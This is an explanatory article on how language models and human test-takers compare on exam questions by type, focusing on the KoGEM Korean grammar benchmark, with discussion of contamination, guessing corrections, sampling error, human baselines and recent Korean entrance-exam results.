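# Memorisation and reasoning in exam results: language models and human test-takers compared by question type

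## How exams are used to compare models with people

Exam benchmarks are collections of questions from school tests, university entrance papers and professional licensing exams. Researchers give the questions to language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and count the correct answers. If people have answered the same questions, researchers can compare their scores with the models' scores. Some also sort the questions by subject or by the skill each seems to need, as *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* (2025) did with 1,524 questions on Korean grammar. This shows where models do better or worse than people, though it is harder to explain why.

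An item is one exam question with its answer options and its official answer. A question type is a group of items classified under the same subject or skill in a benchmark. The gap is human accuracy minus model accuracy on the same items, in percentage points, so it is negative when the model is more accurate.

### Why researchers turned to exams

Subject experts write exam questions, and the official answers let a program mark thousands of responses without a human judge. Examining bodies sometimes publish candidates' results too, so researchers don't always have to recruit people for the comparison. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) contains 8,062 questions from exams that include the American SAT and the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. The paper treats these exams as officially recognised standards of human ability because about 12 million people take the Gaokao each year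 and 1.7 million take the SAT. To keep marking consistent, it uses only multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions and excludes any that need a human marker, such as essays.

Comparisons by question type began at about the same time. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with law students on each category of the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. The human figures came from the body that writes the exam. GPT-3.5 did not pass, and the paper offered two explanations for its weak categories. Its training data might have lacked the relevant law, or the examiners' deliberately confusing wording might have caused errors even where the data covered the law. The category scores could not show which explanation was correct.

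OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) drew wide attention to models' exam scores. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, which OpenAI placed around the 90th percentile of human candidates. GPT-3.5 had reached about the 10th. GPT-4's results were uneven on the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, where it ranked near the 99th percentile in the verbal section and the 54th in writing. A later critique, *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found a similar split within the bar exam. Compared with first-time candidates, GPT-4 ranked at about the 79th percentile on multiple choice and the 42nd on essays.

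Other critics doubted that equal scores meant equal abilities. Examiners do not ask about things that every candidate already knows. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, told VentureBeat that no biology test includes a question about whether each animal is born, lives for a while and dies, though anyone running a laboratory needs to know this. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, put the objection in statistical terms. Psychologists calibrate a test on a defined human population. Comparing two populations requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of answers in both populations. Researchers cannot assume that this holds between people and models.

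The main example in that paper is a personality test, which, unlike an exam, has no correct answers. The number of exam questions a model gets right is a fact, however the model produced its answers. The objection applies to inferring from that number that the model has the ability the examiners meant to test.

### Three ways to a correct answer

In an invented spelling question, a test-taker must choose the correct spelling from (A) *noticable*, (B) *noticeable*, (C) *notisable* and (D) *noticeible*. There are three ways to reach B, and all earn the same mark. The first is item memorisation, where the test-taker has already seen this question with its answer. The second is recall, where the test-taker remembers the spelling of *noticeable*, a common word in print, without having seen the question. The third is rule application. English keeps a silent *e* after a soft *c* or *g* when the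 ending begins with *a* or *o*, so *notice* keeps its *e* before *-able*.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) draw related distinctions with slightly different boundaries. They define "memorization" as near-exact retrieval of previously seen text, which typically survives only small changes of wording. "Comprehension" covers learned associations that still work after a paraphrase. "Reasoning" is a search through intermediate concepts, in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far.

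Item memorisation matches the guide's category of memorization, but recall can fall under either memorization or comprehension. One of the guide's sample items asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. Someone who recites the stored definition of "appeal to ignorance" is memorizing, while someone who can retrieve the same fact however the question is worded shows comprehension. Recall differs from rule application because nobody can derive that name from the question alone. Rule application is closest to what the guide calls reasoning, although a rule as short as the one for *noticeable* takes very little search.

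New items can show which route a test-taker used when the original item cannot. If the examiner shuffles the options, a test-taker who remembered only the letter B will fail. If the examiner invents a verb, *to brince*, and asks for the adjective, a test-taker cannot recall the spelling but can still use the rule to form *brinceable*. People use all these routes too, since students drill past papers and learn word lists. A question type labelled "spelling rules" may therefore contain many items that both models and people answer from recall. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, identifies this as the main worry about knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, since a "reasoning" test that needs only factual recall does not measure reasoning.

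Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, makes item memorisation possible. Past exam papers are prone to it because so many are public. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming contest website Codeforces, but none of ten recent ones. Nwadike and colleagues describe a milder form of contamination, in which a model has been trained on a benchmark's practice examples but not its test items. A model trained on three school mathematics problems may still need to reason to solve a fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to apply a familiar pattern.

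OpenAI scored GPT-4 on exams with and without the questions it found in the model's training data, and reported the lower score. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that its text-matching method would miss a question with changed names and numbers. Keeping the questions secret is a surer protection. The US standards agency NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

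Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a single pass through an ordinary model's network allows only a fixed depth of computation, whereas written steps let the model store partial results and continue for as long as the problem requires. A weakness of GPT-4 on multi-step items in 2023 is therefore poor evidence about how well a reasoning model applies rules today. However, the written steps are not conclusive evidence of how a model found its answer, because the answer has sometimes stayed the same when experimenters shortened the steps or put errors into them.

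### Human baselines, floors and ceilings

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the test items, together with who they were and how they took the test. The choice of group can affect the comparison as much as the choice of model. GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 was ranked near the 90th percentile, which matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* estimated that the same score was at about the 68th percentile among July candidates, about the 62nd among first-time candidates, and between the 45th and the 48th among those who passed.

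Comparisons between models and people also depend on test conditions. Bar exam candidates work without books, while a model stores much of its training text in compressed form. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, testers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions and resources they had, and any difference between the human test and the model's.

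Floor and ceiling effects hide differences between test-takers whose scores are close to what guessing would earn or close to 100%. OpenAI's results contain both effects. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each earned the top mark of 5 on the Advanced Placement exams, taken by American high-school students, in art history, environmental science and psychology, so the marks can't be used to measure progress between the two models. In Codeforces contests, GPT-4 was rated 392 and GPT-3.5 260, but both fell into the same band, below the 5th percentile. Ceilings have since become the more common problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) described many large benchmarks of school-level questions as largely saturated. If people and models both score 97% on a question type, the similarity mostly means that the questions were easy.

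### The arithmetic of a fair comparison

Raw accuracy includes lucky guesses, and the number of answer options determines how many. Suppose that a test-taker knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. If the chance level is *c*, accuracy is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

*k* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

An accuracy of 40% therefore becomes 25% after correction if each question has five options (*c* = 20%), and 20% if it has four (*c* = 25%). Schoolteachers may know the same correction as a penalty for wrong answers. Frary's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* describes it as subtracting a proportion of the wrong answers from the right ones. On 100 five-option items with 40 right and 60 wrong, the marker subtracts a quarter of the 60 wrong answers from the 40 right ones, which also gives 25.

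Recent benchmarks such as *MuseBench* (2026), on audiovisual art, and *FactoryBench* (2026), on industrial machines, use the formula to put questions with different numbers of options on one scale. *FactoryBench* gives the example of a 50% score, which is above chance if guessing earns 25% but not if guessing also earns 50%.

The derivation of the correction for guessing assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called "usually totally implausible". People often rule out an option or two before guessing, and a model's wrong choices need not be random either. It is therefore safer to read a corrected score as accuracy on a stretched scale than as the share of answers known. The correction also widens gaps between scores, so a gap of 12 points becomes 15 with five options per question and 16 with four.

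Scores on question types with few items are also imprecise. If a model answers *N* independent items with accuracy *p*, the standard error, which is the typical amount by which the chance selection of items shifts the score, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). At 50% on 29 items that is about 9 points, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. On 1,524 items the standard error would be 1.3 points, so a benchmark can measure overall accuracy precisely but accuracy on one question type only roughly. Bowyer and colleagues advise treating each subset separately because questions from different subsets cannot be treated as independent draws from a single distribution, so the size of the whole benchmark does not justify the usual interval. They also found the usual intervals too narrow for small samples. In simulations with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

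This error matters only when a claim goes beyond the questions tested. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The claim that a model got half of these 29 items right needs no allowance for the choice of items, but the claim that models are weak at pronunciation rules needs one.

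Equal differences in percentage points also need not be equal differences in ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* treats accuracy as only a ranking of ability unless there is a fitted statistical model behind it. Test researchers often convert accuracy, *p*, to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This is the scale of the Rasch model, which predicts the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about the same size as a rise from 73% to 88%, although the first is 23 points and the second 15. The odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1 at 50%, about 2.7 to 1 at 73% and about 7.3 to 1 at 88%, so each rise multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and adds about 1 to the log-odds.

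Even an exact gap is a difference between two scores, and either score can change it. These invented figures show the gap, in percentage points, for two levels of human accuracy and two levels of model accuracy:

| | Model accuracy 50% | Model accuracy 70% |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Human accuracy 80%** | 30 | 10 |
| **Human accuracy 60%** | 10 | −10 |

Suppose people score 80% and a model 50% on pronunciation items, a gap of 30 points, and the gap on spelling items is only 10. The model may have scored 70% on spelling while people again scored 80%, as one would expect if stored spellings helped it. Or the model may have scored 50% again while people scored 60%, perhaps because the items tested obscure conventions that few of them had learned. In that case the gap is smaller only because people found the spelling items harder, and the model is no better at spelling than at pronunciation.

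## Korean grammar exams: scores by question type

*Polishing Every Facet of the GEM*, a paper from Korea University, introduces the Korean Grammar Evaluation Benchmark (KoGEM) and compares 27 language models with people on its 1,524 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams. People outscored the average model by 35 points on phonology, the part of grammar that deals with sounds. Their lead was smallest, at 19 points, on norms, the official conventions for matters such as spelling, standard pronunciation and loanwords.

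### Where the questions come from

The researchers took the items from four kinds of official exam for native speakers.

| Exam | Who takes it | Years | Items | Options per item |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| National United Achievement Test (NUAT) | High-school students, as practice for the CSAT | 2006–2024 | 861 | 5 |
| Civil service exams | Applicants for national and local government jobs | 2006–2023 | 415 | 4 |
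| High School Qualification Exam | People who want to qualify for high-school graduation by exam | 2001–2024 | 178 | 4 |
| College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) | University applicants | 1994–2023 | 70 | 5 |

The researchers extracted the text from published exam papers with character-recognition software and corrected it by hand. They left out questions that depended mainly on an image, because the models would see only text. Three Korean-language majors then independently sorted the items into five categories and 16 subcategories. They settled each label by majority vote and discussed their disagreements. If an item touched on two categories, they chose the one that best fitted the correct answer.

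The labels record which part of grammar each item tests, but not whether it requires recall or rule application. Any claim about memory therefore depends on assumptions about what a typical item in each category requires.

### What the five categories contain

Of the 213 phonology items, 187 concern phonological alternation, the way sounds change when they meet. Koreans write the word for soup with the syllables *guk* and *mul* but pronounce it *gung-mul*. The *k* sound at the end of *guk* turns into *ng* because the next consonant, *m*, is a nasal. In one item, the test-taker reads that when two sounds meet, either the first or the second may change to resemble the other, and must then pick the odd one out of five words. The answer is *Jongno*, a Seoul place name written *jong-ro*, because its second sound changes. In the other four words the first sound changes, as in *guk-min* (the people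 of a nation), pronounced *gung-min*. The item supplies the definitions and some examples, but the test-taker has to know or work out how the five words sound.

The 268 morphology items cover parts of speech, word formation, and morphemes, which are the smallest units of meaning. In one item, based on the sentence "Yeonghee put the book at home and went to school", the task is to choose the option containing only morphemes that carry a core meaning but cannot stand alone. The answer is the pair of verb stems *noh-* (put) and *ga-* (go), since a Korean verb stem needs an ending. *Chaek* (book) can stand alone, and *-go* (and) has only a grammatical function.

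Syntax is the largest category, with 438 items on sentence structure and features such as tense, negation and honorifics. One item has five statements about three sentences, and the task is to pick the wrong statement. The wrong one is that, in "Dongju gazed at the twinkling stars", "stars" is an object in both the main clause and the clause inside it. "Stars" is actually the object of "gazed at" but the subject of "twinkling".

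Of the 385 semantics items, 167 test vocabulary, 165 test relations between word meanings, and 53 test pragmatics, the use of language in context. In one vocabulary item, the same verb must complete three sentences, roughly "people ___ him a genius", "luck ___ more luck" and "he inwardly ___ with delight". The answer is *bureuda*, to call, which also appears in the Korean idiom for rejoicing. In one pragmatics item, test-takers read that speakers can make a request indirectly through a plain statement, then choose which of five remarks does so. The answer is a son's "Mom, I'm so hungry", to which his mother replies that she will get him something right away.

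Some of the 220 norms items test knowledge that nobody could derive. In one, test-takers must pick the pair of synonyms that includes a word that isn't officially standard, so they have to know that both *cheondung* and *ure* are standard words for thunder. Others depend on a rule. For example, Koreans write the ending that means "rate" as *-yul* after a vowel or *n*, and as *-ryul* after other consonants. A test-taker who knows this can reject the misspelling *hapgyeok-yul* (pass rate) in one of the options without having seen the word before.

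The norms category also includes 36 items on standard pronunciation, which overlap with phonology. In one such item, an option gives *mal-tta* as the pronunciation of *malk-da* ("clear"), but the standard is *mak-tta*. The 18 items on romanisation, the spelling of Korean in Latin letters, can also depend on sound because the official system follows pronunciation. For example, the place name that Koreans write as *dong-rae* becomes *Dongnae*.

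### How the models and the people took the test

Most of the 27 models date from 2024 and early 2025. Eight were trained mainly on Korean and 19 mainly on English. Each model received the text in the same order as human candidates, with no solved examples. The prompt asked for the number of the correct option and an explanation of at most 100 characters. An ordinary model that follows this order gives its answer before explaining it, and 100 characters leave little room for working. OpenAI's o1-preview and three smaller reasoning models could work through a problem before answering.

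Adding five solved examples to the prompt helped the stronger models a little. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 57.9% to 60.9%, and its accuracy on phonology rose from 44.6% to 51.2%. The overall accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 60.0% to 62.2%. EEVE, a small Korean model, got slightly worse. The main results are therefore somewhat lower than what the better models of the time could achieve, and for GPT-4o the gap is largest in phonology.

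For the CSAT and the NUAT, the human scores are the percentage of exam-takers who answered each question correctly. Megastudy, a private education company, publishes these figures, which draw on more than 10,000 responses. The researchers found no such figures for the other two exams, so they paid 352 people to answer the questions through an online research company. First-year university students who had finished the relevant curriculum within the past year took the High School Qualification Exam items, and current civil servants, from their teens to their 60s, took the civil service items. Each person answered at most 20 questions, and each question received at least ten answers, at a cost of about $0.24 each.

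The human scores may not cover every item. Megastudy has published its figures since 2016, but the CSAT items go back to 1994 and the NUAT items to 2006, and the paper gives no other source for human scores on the older items. Missing scores for some of these items would also explain a discrepancy in the averages. Weighting the average model's score on each exam by the number of items gives its reported overall accuracy of 40.2%. The same calculation for people gives about 65%, but the paper reports 63.0%. If scores are missing, the gaps between people and models are based on partly different questions.

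### The scores

This table shows accuracy in each category, in per cent. The average covers all 27 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview.

| Category | Items | Average model | GPT-4o | o1-preview | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phonology | 213 | 31.3 | 44.6 | 71.8 | 66.7 |
| Morphology | 268 | 37.1 | 51.5 | 79.5 | 57.0 |
| Syntax | 438 | 39.0 | 55.5 | 80.1 | 64.8 |
| Semantics | 385 | 51.4 | 72.0 | 89.4 | 70.8 |
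| Norms | 220 | 35.7 | 58.6 | 79.1 | 54.3 |
| **All items** | **1,524** | **40.2** | **57.9** | **81.0** | **63.0** |

Only o1-preview beat people overall, by 18 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell 3 points short and GPT-4o 5 points. Seven models scored below 31%, when guessing would have earned 22%. The models' average therefore depends partly on how many small models the researchers included, and those models' low scores leave little room for differences between categories to appear.

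Still, phonology was the category most favourable to people in all three comparisons. People led GPT-4o by 22 points in phonology but trailed it slightly in semantics and norms. In phonology, o1-preview led people by only 5 points, compared with 25 in norms.

The evidence that models do relatively well on norms is weaker. The average model trailed people by 18.6 points in norms, only slightly less than in semantics (19.5) and morphology (19.9). Its accuracy on norms was lower than in any other category except phonology. The gap is small largely because people did badly on norms too.

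The subcategories vary more. The next table gives seven of the 16, in order of the average model's gap.

| Subcategory | Items | Average model (%) | GPT-4o (%) | o1-preview (%) | People (%) | Gap, average model (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phonological alternation | 187 | 29.1 | 41.7 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 37.9 |
| Standard pronunciation | 36 | 24.0 | 50.0 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 34.5 |
| Pragmatics | 53 | 43.6 | 54.7 | 86.8 | 76.5 | 32.9 |
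| Morphemes | 29 | 35.4 | 34.5 | 72.4 | 62.3 | 26.9 |
| Vocabulary | 167 | 56.2 | 78.4 | 91.0 | 70.9 | 14.7 |
| Parts of speech | 87 | 38.5 | 57.5 | 81.6 | 50.7 | 12.2 |
| Romanisation | 18 | 35.2 | 61.1 | 72.2 | 41.7 | 6.5 |

The two largest gaps are both on pronunciation questions, one set classed under phonology and the other under norms. On the other 26 phonology items, which cover the inventory of Korean sounds and how they form syllables, the gap was only 17 points. The average model's weakness is therefore better described as pronunciation than as phonology.

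Pragmatics and vocabulary both belong to the semantics category, but the gap between people and the average model was more than twice as large in pragmatics. Models scored lower on pragmatics than on vocabulary, while people scored higher, so both contributed to the larger gap. Romanisation had the smallest gap of all 16 subcategories, even though it can depend on pronunciation. People got only 41.7% of the romanisation items right, and that figure is imprecise because there were only 18 items.

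The reasoning model o1-preview scored higher than people in every subcategory. Its smallest lead, 3.1 points, was in phonological alternation. The standard error of its score on those 187 items is about 3.4 points, so o1-preview might not be ahead on a new set of similar questions.

### Memory, experience and intuition

The researchers explain these results mainly by contrasting memorised knowledge with what they call "experiential knowledge". They argue that many vocabulary questions require only the memorised meaning of a word, which a model can learn from text. People learn how words sound by hearing and saying them, and they learn what speakers intend by taking part in conversations. A Korean speaker who sees the written form *guk-mul* may recall the pronunciation at once and notice the change from *k* to *ng*, while a text-only model has only the spelling to work from.

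The other explanations also rely on intuition. The researchers suggest that people did poorly on parts of speech because they understand words in context without sorting them into classes, whereas models can detect the classes from patterns in text. They suggest that people did better on morphemes because they instinctively break words into meaningful parts. Models process text in chunks called tokens, whose boundaries need not match those of morphemes. For sentence structure, they note that Korean word order is flexible. The Korean for "I eat rice" can translate word for word as "I rice eat" or "I eat, rice". The researchers think people learn to cope with this through experience.

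Norms are harder to fit into the account. The researchers attribute the small gap to these items' heavy reliance on rote knowledge, but they suspect the scores are low because models have read few texts that set out the official rules. Both may be true, since knowledge that suits memorisation still has to be in the training data. But a theory that uses different mechanisms to explain the low scores and the small gap would be hard to refute from these numbers.

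The researchers also timed s1-32B, a reasoning model, and found that it took longest on phonological alternation, morphemes and pragmatics, where people also had large leads over the average model. They read the longer times as a sign of difficulty, but longer questions might also take more time, and some pragmatics items contain several short dialogues.

People also scored higher on the CSAT and the NUAT, which contain more questions on phonology, morphology and syntax, than on the civil service exams, which contain more on norms and semantics. The researchers conclude that people do better on questions that need "empirical knowledge, reasoning, and intuition" than on those that need memorised words and norms. However, different people took the different exams, so differences between the test-takers may also explain the gap.

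The paper's conclusion lists "syntactic rule application" alongside memorisation as something models do well, which differs from the simpler claim that models remember while people apply rules. The researchers mean features such as tense, voice and honorifics, which follow well-defined rules. The models' scores support the claim about rule application only weakly. The average model got 41.7% of the syntactic-feature items right, 4 points more than on sentence structure. People scored 24 points higher than the average model on the syntactic-feature items, slightly more than their 23-point lead on the whole benchmark.

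If the researchers are right about how people answer these questions, the human lead in phonology comes partly from memory for sounds. Someone who already knows how *gung-mul* sounds can recall it, whereas a model that has only the spelling would have to apply the rule about nasals. Most of the models in the study had little room to write out the steps.

Pragmatics doesn't fit a contrast between memory and rules either. "I'm so hungry" is a request when a son says it to his mother as he comes home, but the same words could be part of a medical complaint, so no general rule makes them a request.

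The researchers describe phonology as requiring "multimodal reasoning", which combines written text with sound, and conclude that models struggle with "intuitive reasoning and real-world knowledge". The category scores don't show whether models lack experience or fail to reason, so the researchers also tried adding written pronunciations to the answer options.

### Scores on the November 2026 entrance exam

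KoGEM's scores come from models that developers have long since replaced. The CSAT, one of KoGEM's sources, gives a better idea of what models can do now. In November 2025, 554,174 people took the exam, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025). Because the questions are new each year, a model tested just after the exam is published is unlikely to have seen them in training.

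Gu Yu-gyeom, a software student at Soonchunhyang University, tested models on the November 2026 exam as soon as the questions and answers came out. 이 (2026) reported in *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은*, an article for the technology site ZDNet Korea, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon earned the full 450 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each earned 449.3. The models had no search engine or calculator. Gu gave them every elective subject and averaged the results, whereas a student chooses a few. The test was unofficial, and settings such as the amount of reasoning differed between models.

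The best Korean model, K-EXAONE 2.5 from LG AI Research, scored 414.7. It scored 98 in Korean and lost most of its points in the social studies and science electives, where it earned 70.7 out of 100. An earlier LG model, EXAONE-3.5-32B, answered 28.6% of KoGEM's 70 CSAT items correctly. That result is not directly comparable with the 98, because most of the Korean section tests reading and literature and only a small part tests grammar. Even so, a model that scores 98 cannot have missed many grammar questions.

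Other subjects show the same rise. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) gave chatbots the 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions from the same exam. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 correctly, though it used a program to check two of its mathematics answers. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, got 71 right. It left two questions unanswered because it could not reliably read a chart and a graph, so those omissions are weak evidence of its ability in English or mathematics. The free version of ChatGPT answered every English question correctly but only 32 of the mathematics questions, and marked 12 others as unconfirmed.

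Comparing the gap between people and a model across question types is less informative when the model scores perfectly, because the differences then come entirely from the human scores. If a model answered every KoGEM item correctly, it would lead people by 29 points in semantics, 33 in phonology and 46 in norms. People would still do worst relative to the model in norms, as they did with o1-preview, but they would do best in semantics instead of phonology.

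Cheaper models still make enough mistakes to compare. ZDNet Korea gave the Korean section to Astra and to Luna, an OpenAI model built for speed and low cost. Students answer 34 common questions and 11 from an elective, either Speech and Writing or Language and Media, which includes grammar. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] "아스트라 100점 vs 루나 83점"…수능 국어 푼 챗GPT, 오답 들여다보니* reported that Astra scored 100 with either elective, while Luna scored 88 with Speech and Writing and 83 with Language and Media.

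Luna answered all 17 questions on non-fiction reading correctly, including those on passages about computer memory and the law of defamation. It missed three grammar questions about the structure of words and sentences, and two questions about characters in a classical novel. On another question, its response included the correct fact that a student presentation contained no tourist route, but it chose the option stating that the route was there. That error, at least, did not come from missing knowledge. The grammar errors resemble the older KoGEM results in that a model that scored well on reading still had difficulty with grammar. However, they did not concern pronunciation, and three questions answered once by one model are very little evidence.

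The human figures for this exam are also too coarse for a comparison by question type. 장 (2026), in *[2027 수능] 국어 95점·수학 확통 89점…1등급 커트라인 윤곽, 국어만 ‘껑충’* reported estimates that students needed about 95 points with Speech and Writing, or 91 with Language and Media, for the top grade in Korean. Luna would have fallen short of that grade by 7 or 8 points with either elective. The cut-offs do not show whether students at Luna's level would have got the same grammar questions wrong.

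High scores on the Korean section do not always require the skills that the questions appear to test. Two days before the 2026 exam, the newspaper Herald Business gave an AI model four literature questions from the previous year's paper without the literary text. 장 (2026) reported in *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다* that the model got all four right by reasoning from the answer options. Those questions had been public for a year, so the model might also have seen them or discussions of them in training.

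## What explains the Korean results: memory, reasoning, sound or the sample

People's lead over the average KoGEM model was largest in phonology and smallest in norms. The researchers attribute this to models lacking experience of speech but being able to memorise facts. Other possible explanations are that most of the models had little chance to reason before answering, or that different people answered the phonology and norms questions. *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* includes two extra experiments, and its tables are detailed enough to check these explanations against one another.

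### Giving models the pronunciation

To test whether the lack of sound was the problem, the researchers added written pronunciations to the answer options of the 187 items on phonological alternation. They generated these with g2pK, a program that respells Korean text as people pronounce it. For example, it respells *malk-seup-ni-da* ("is clear") as *mak-sseum-ni-da*. In a parallel test on the 29 morpheme items, they used a program called Kiwi to split the options into their meaningful parts.

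The paper reports that pronunciations raised scores by 3.1% to 26.3% and word parts by 7.1% to 20.0%. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10 correct answers to 12 counts as 20%. The gains look smaller when expressed as numbers of questions, which can be calculated from the published scores and percentages.

| Added text | Model | Correct before | Correct after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
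|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pronunciation (187 items) | GPT-4o | 78 | 82 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | 101 | 42.8 | 54.0 |
| | o1-preview | 131 | 135 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| Word parts (29 items) | GPT-4o | 10 | 12 | 34.5 | 41.4 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 15 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| | o1-preview | 21 | 25 | 72.4 | 86.2 |

People got 66.9% of the alternation items right. Claude scored 24 points lower and GPT-4o 25 points lower. The pronunciations reduced Claude's deficit by almost half, but GPT-4o's by less than a tenth.

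Only Claude's gain is clearly more than chance. A change of prompt can turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and the paper gives only the net result. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, a net gain of 21 would be surprising unless well over 100 of Claude's 187 answers had switched. GPT-4o's net gain of four is much less surprising, because even if only four of its answers had switched, all four would have gone in its favour one time in 16. The gains on morphemes are also no more than four questions each.

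The added text shows a model how words sound and also gives it the result of applying the sound rules. In the item about which of two neighbouring sounds changes, a model given *guk-min* beside *gung-min* only has to notice that the first syllable is different. If the main difficulty were a lack of knowledge about how words sound, the added text should have removed most of it, but GPT-4o still got 105 of the 187 items wrong. Some of those items may have had options that were statements about a rule, where respelling would add little. For the others, the remaining difficulty must lie in comparing the two forms, understanding the grammatical terms, or choosing an answer before working anything out.

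Five solved examples had almost the opposite effect, raising accuracy on phonology as a whole by 6.6 points for GPT-4o but only 1.6 for Claude. GPT-4o's gain was larger than the one it got from pronunciations on alternation items. It may have needed examples of how to approach the questions, while Claude may have lacked the pronunciations or not produced them unprompted. The researchers say that the experiment cannot distinguish a model that lacks knowledge of pronunciation from one that has it but does not use it.

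The paper describes GPT-4o as able to analyse and generate sound, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as able to process audio, which is another problem for the idea that the models had never been exposed to speech. Yet GPT-4o did slightly worse on phonological alternation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the paper does not describe as an audio model. GPT-4o's phonology score was also 13 points below its overall score, about the same shortfall as Claude's. GPT-4o was therefore weak in phonology despite being able to process sound, although a model might have learned from audio without being able to use it here, since every question came as text.

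In the timing experiment, the time the reasoning model s1-32B took per question wasn't a reliable measure of difficulty. The researchers took its slowness on phonological alternation, morphemes and pragmatics as a sign of difficulty, but it got 54.7% of the pragmatics items right, compared with 48.0% overall. It got only 33.3% right on standard pronunciation, standard words and loanword spelling, none of which was among its three slowest subcategories.

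### What text models know about sound

A model trained on text can learn something about pronunciation from spelling and from which words occur together. English speakers write *an hour* and *a university*, for instance, because the choice of article depends on the next sound, not the next letter. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for this kind of information in the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) of three small models. They trained a simple classifier to separate words that begin with a vowel sound from those that begin with a consonant sound, using only words whose first letter gives the right answer. They then tested it on exceptions such as *hour* and *university*. Across the three models, it classified 129 of 132 exceptions correctly, which it could not have done from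 the first letter alone.

To check that the models used this information, Kim and Lee created artificial tokens that differed only in the part of the embedding that marks the first sound. They put each token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", asked for an English translation, and measured the probability of *a* and *an*. As the token became more vowel-like, probability shifted from *a* towards *an*. The tokens were not in any model's training data, so no model could have memorised which article went with them.

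A Korean test gave a similar result. The marker for the object of a verb is *-eul* after a consonant and *-reul* after a vowel. Changing the artificial tokens changed which marker a small LG model chose. This is weaker evidence of knowledge about sound, because Korean spelling already shows whether a syllable ends in a consonant.

When Kim and Lee asked the three models tested in English whether an artificial noun began with a consonant sound or a vowel sound, the same change to the token had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. A model can therefore use information about sound when it writes a sentence but fail to use it when asked about the sound directly. This is the most relevant finding for KoGEM, because exam questions on phonology also ask about sound directly. The models in this experiment had only one to three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training),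 so larger ones may behave differently.

*Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) found a related gap in Chinese between models' knowledge of pronunciation and their ability to use it. Models generally outscored people at writing individual characters in pinyin, the official spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. The researchers then replaced the characters of well-known four-character idioms with others that sound the same, which made the written text nonsense, and asked for the original idiom. Three native speakers, who each answered part of a small sample, were right almost every time, while GPT-4o was right 61.8% of the time.

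GPT-4o had difficulty combining the steps. It converted 99.6% of the nonsense strings into pinyin correctly, and in a separate test it recovered 94.6% of the idioms from their pinyin. Doing these two steps in turn should have given it an accuracy of about 94%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached 97.7% on the original task. The gap between the two models was larger when Yue and colleagues asked for a sentence whose last two syllables both rhymed with those of a given line. GPT-4o managed this 7.2% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 84.8%.

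These results suggest that the models had the pronunciations but could make little use of them in one step. Yue and colleagues also tested models that accept recorded speech on questions about which words sound most alike. These models did better than comparable text models on average but worse on some types of comparison. In its written reasoning, one audio model often transcribed the recording and then compared the words in pinyin, much as a text model would.

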